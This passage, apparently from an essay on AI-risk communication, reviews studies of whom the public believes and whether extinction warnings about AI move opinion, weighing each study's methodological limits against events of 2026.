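### Whom the public believes

Voters seem to discount speakers who have a stake in the issue. In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey took 80 policy questions that pollsters had asked twice, about three months apart on average, and recorded who had supported or opposed each policy on the television news between the two polls or just before the first.

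A single story in which a news commentator probably favoured a policy was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in public support. For experts and research studies the rise was about 3 points, and for presidents about 0.3. Opinion tended to move slightly away from the positions interest groups took. Events such as natural disasters had no clear effect of their own, and seemed to matter mainly through how commentators, experts and politicians interpreted them.

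The estimates are rough, with a margin of error for experts that runs from about half a point to 6 points. Commentators may also have been echoing a consensus that was forming anyway. The study measured support for policies, and did so when most Americans watched the same few networks. Still, its results are consistent with the summer's break-ins causing less uproar than the people who spoke about AI in September.

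A researcher at an AI company is both an expert and an employee with a stake, so the public's reaction may depend on which role people notice. A researcher who resigns is easier to see as an expert. But an expert who seems disinterested can still be wrong, and Page and colleagues could not tell how accurate the experts were. They also suspected that special interests might do more harm by quietly influencing experts than by arguing in public.

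Kestin and Soares measured how much an evening event with one advocate changed the audience's estimates of AI risk. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

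The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. They had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting median was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The survey also had no comparison group and no later follow-up.

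Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares reported this although one of them was the speaker, which counts slightly in the study's favour. We would expect this pattern if newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, but also if they were hearing bad arguments that the experts already knew how to answer.

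### Whether extinction messages can mobilise people

Ten months before Coxon resigned, some campaigners concluded that talk of extinction would not mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was most and which least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best on average, children also ranked near the top, and extinction came last.

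The events of September 2026 went against the broad version of this argument, since many people were evidently able to engage with the idea of their own extinction. A post about AI killing everyone reached a very large audience and drew a response from both parties in Congress. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI gained more salience in one week than in the previous year.

The narrower claim, that concrete harms do more to make people act, may still be right. In November, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, while voters limited data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. That comparison overstates the advantage of the concrete message, because there were ballot questions on data centres but none on extinction.

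The survey forced people to choose among messages, so the extinction message could rank last without being weak. It also tested slogans on their own, whereas in September a resignation, a colleague's support and the summer's break-ins backed up the message. A better test would give people the same extinction warning from a chief executive, a departing researcher or a campaigner, and then compare how many in each group signed a petition.
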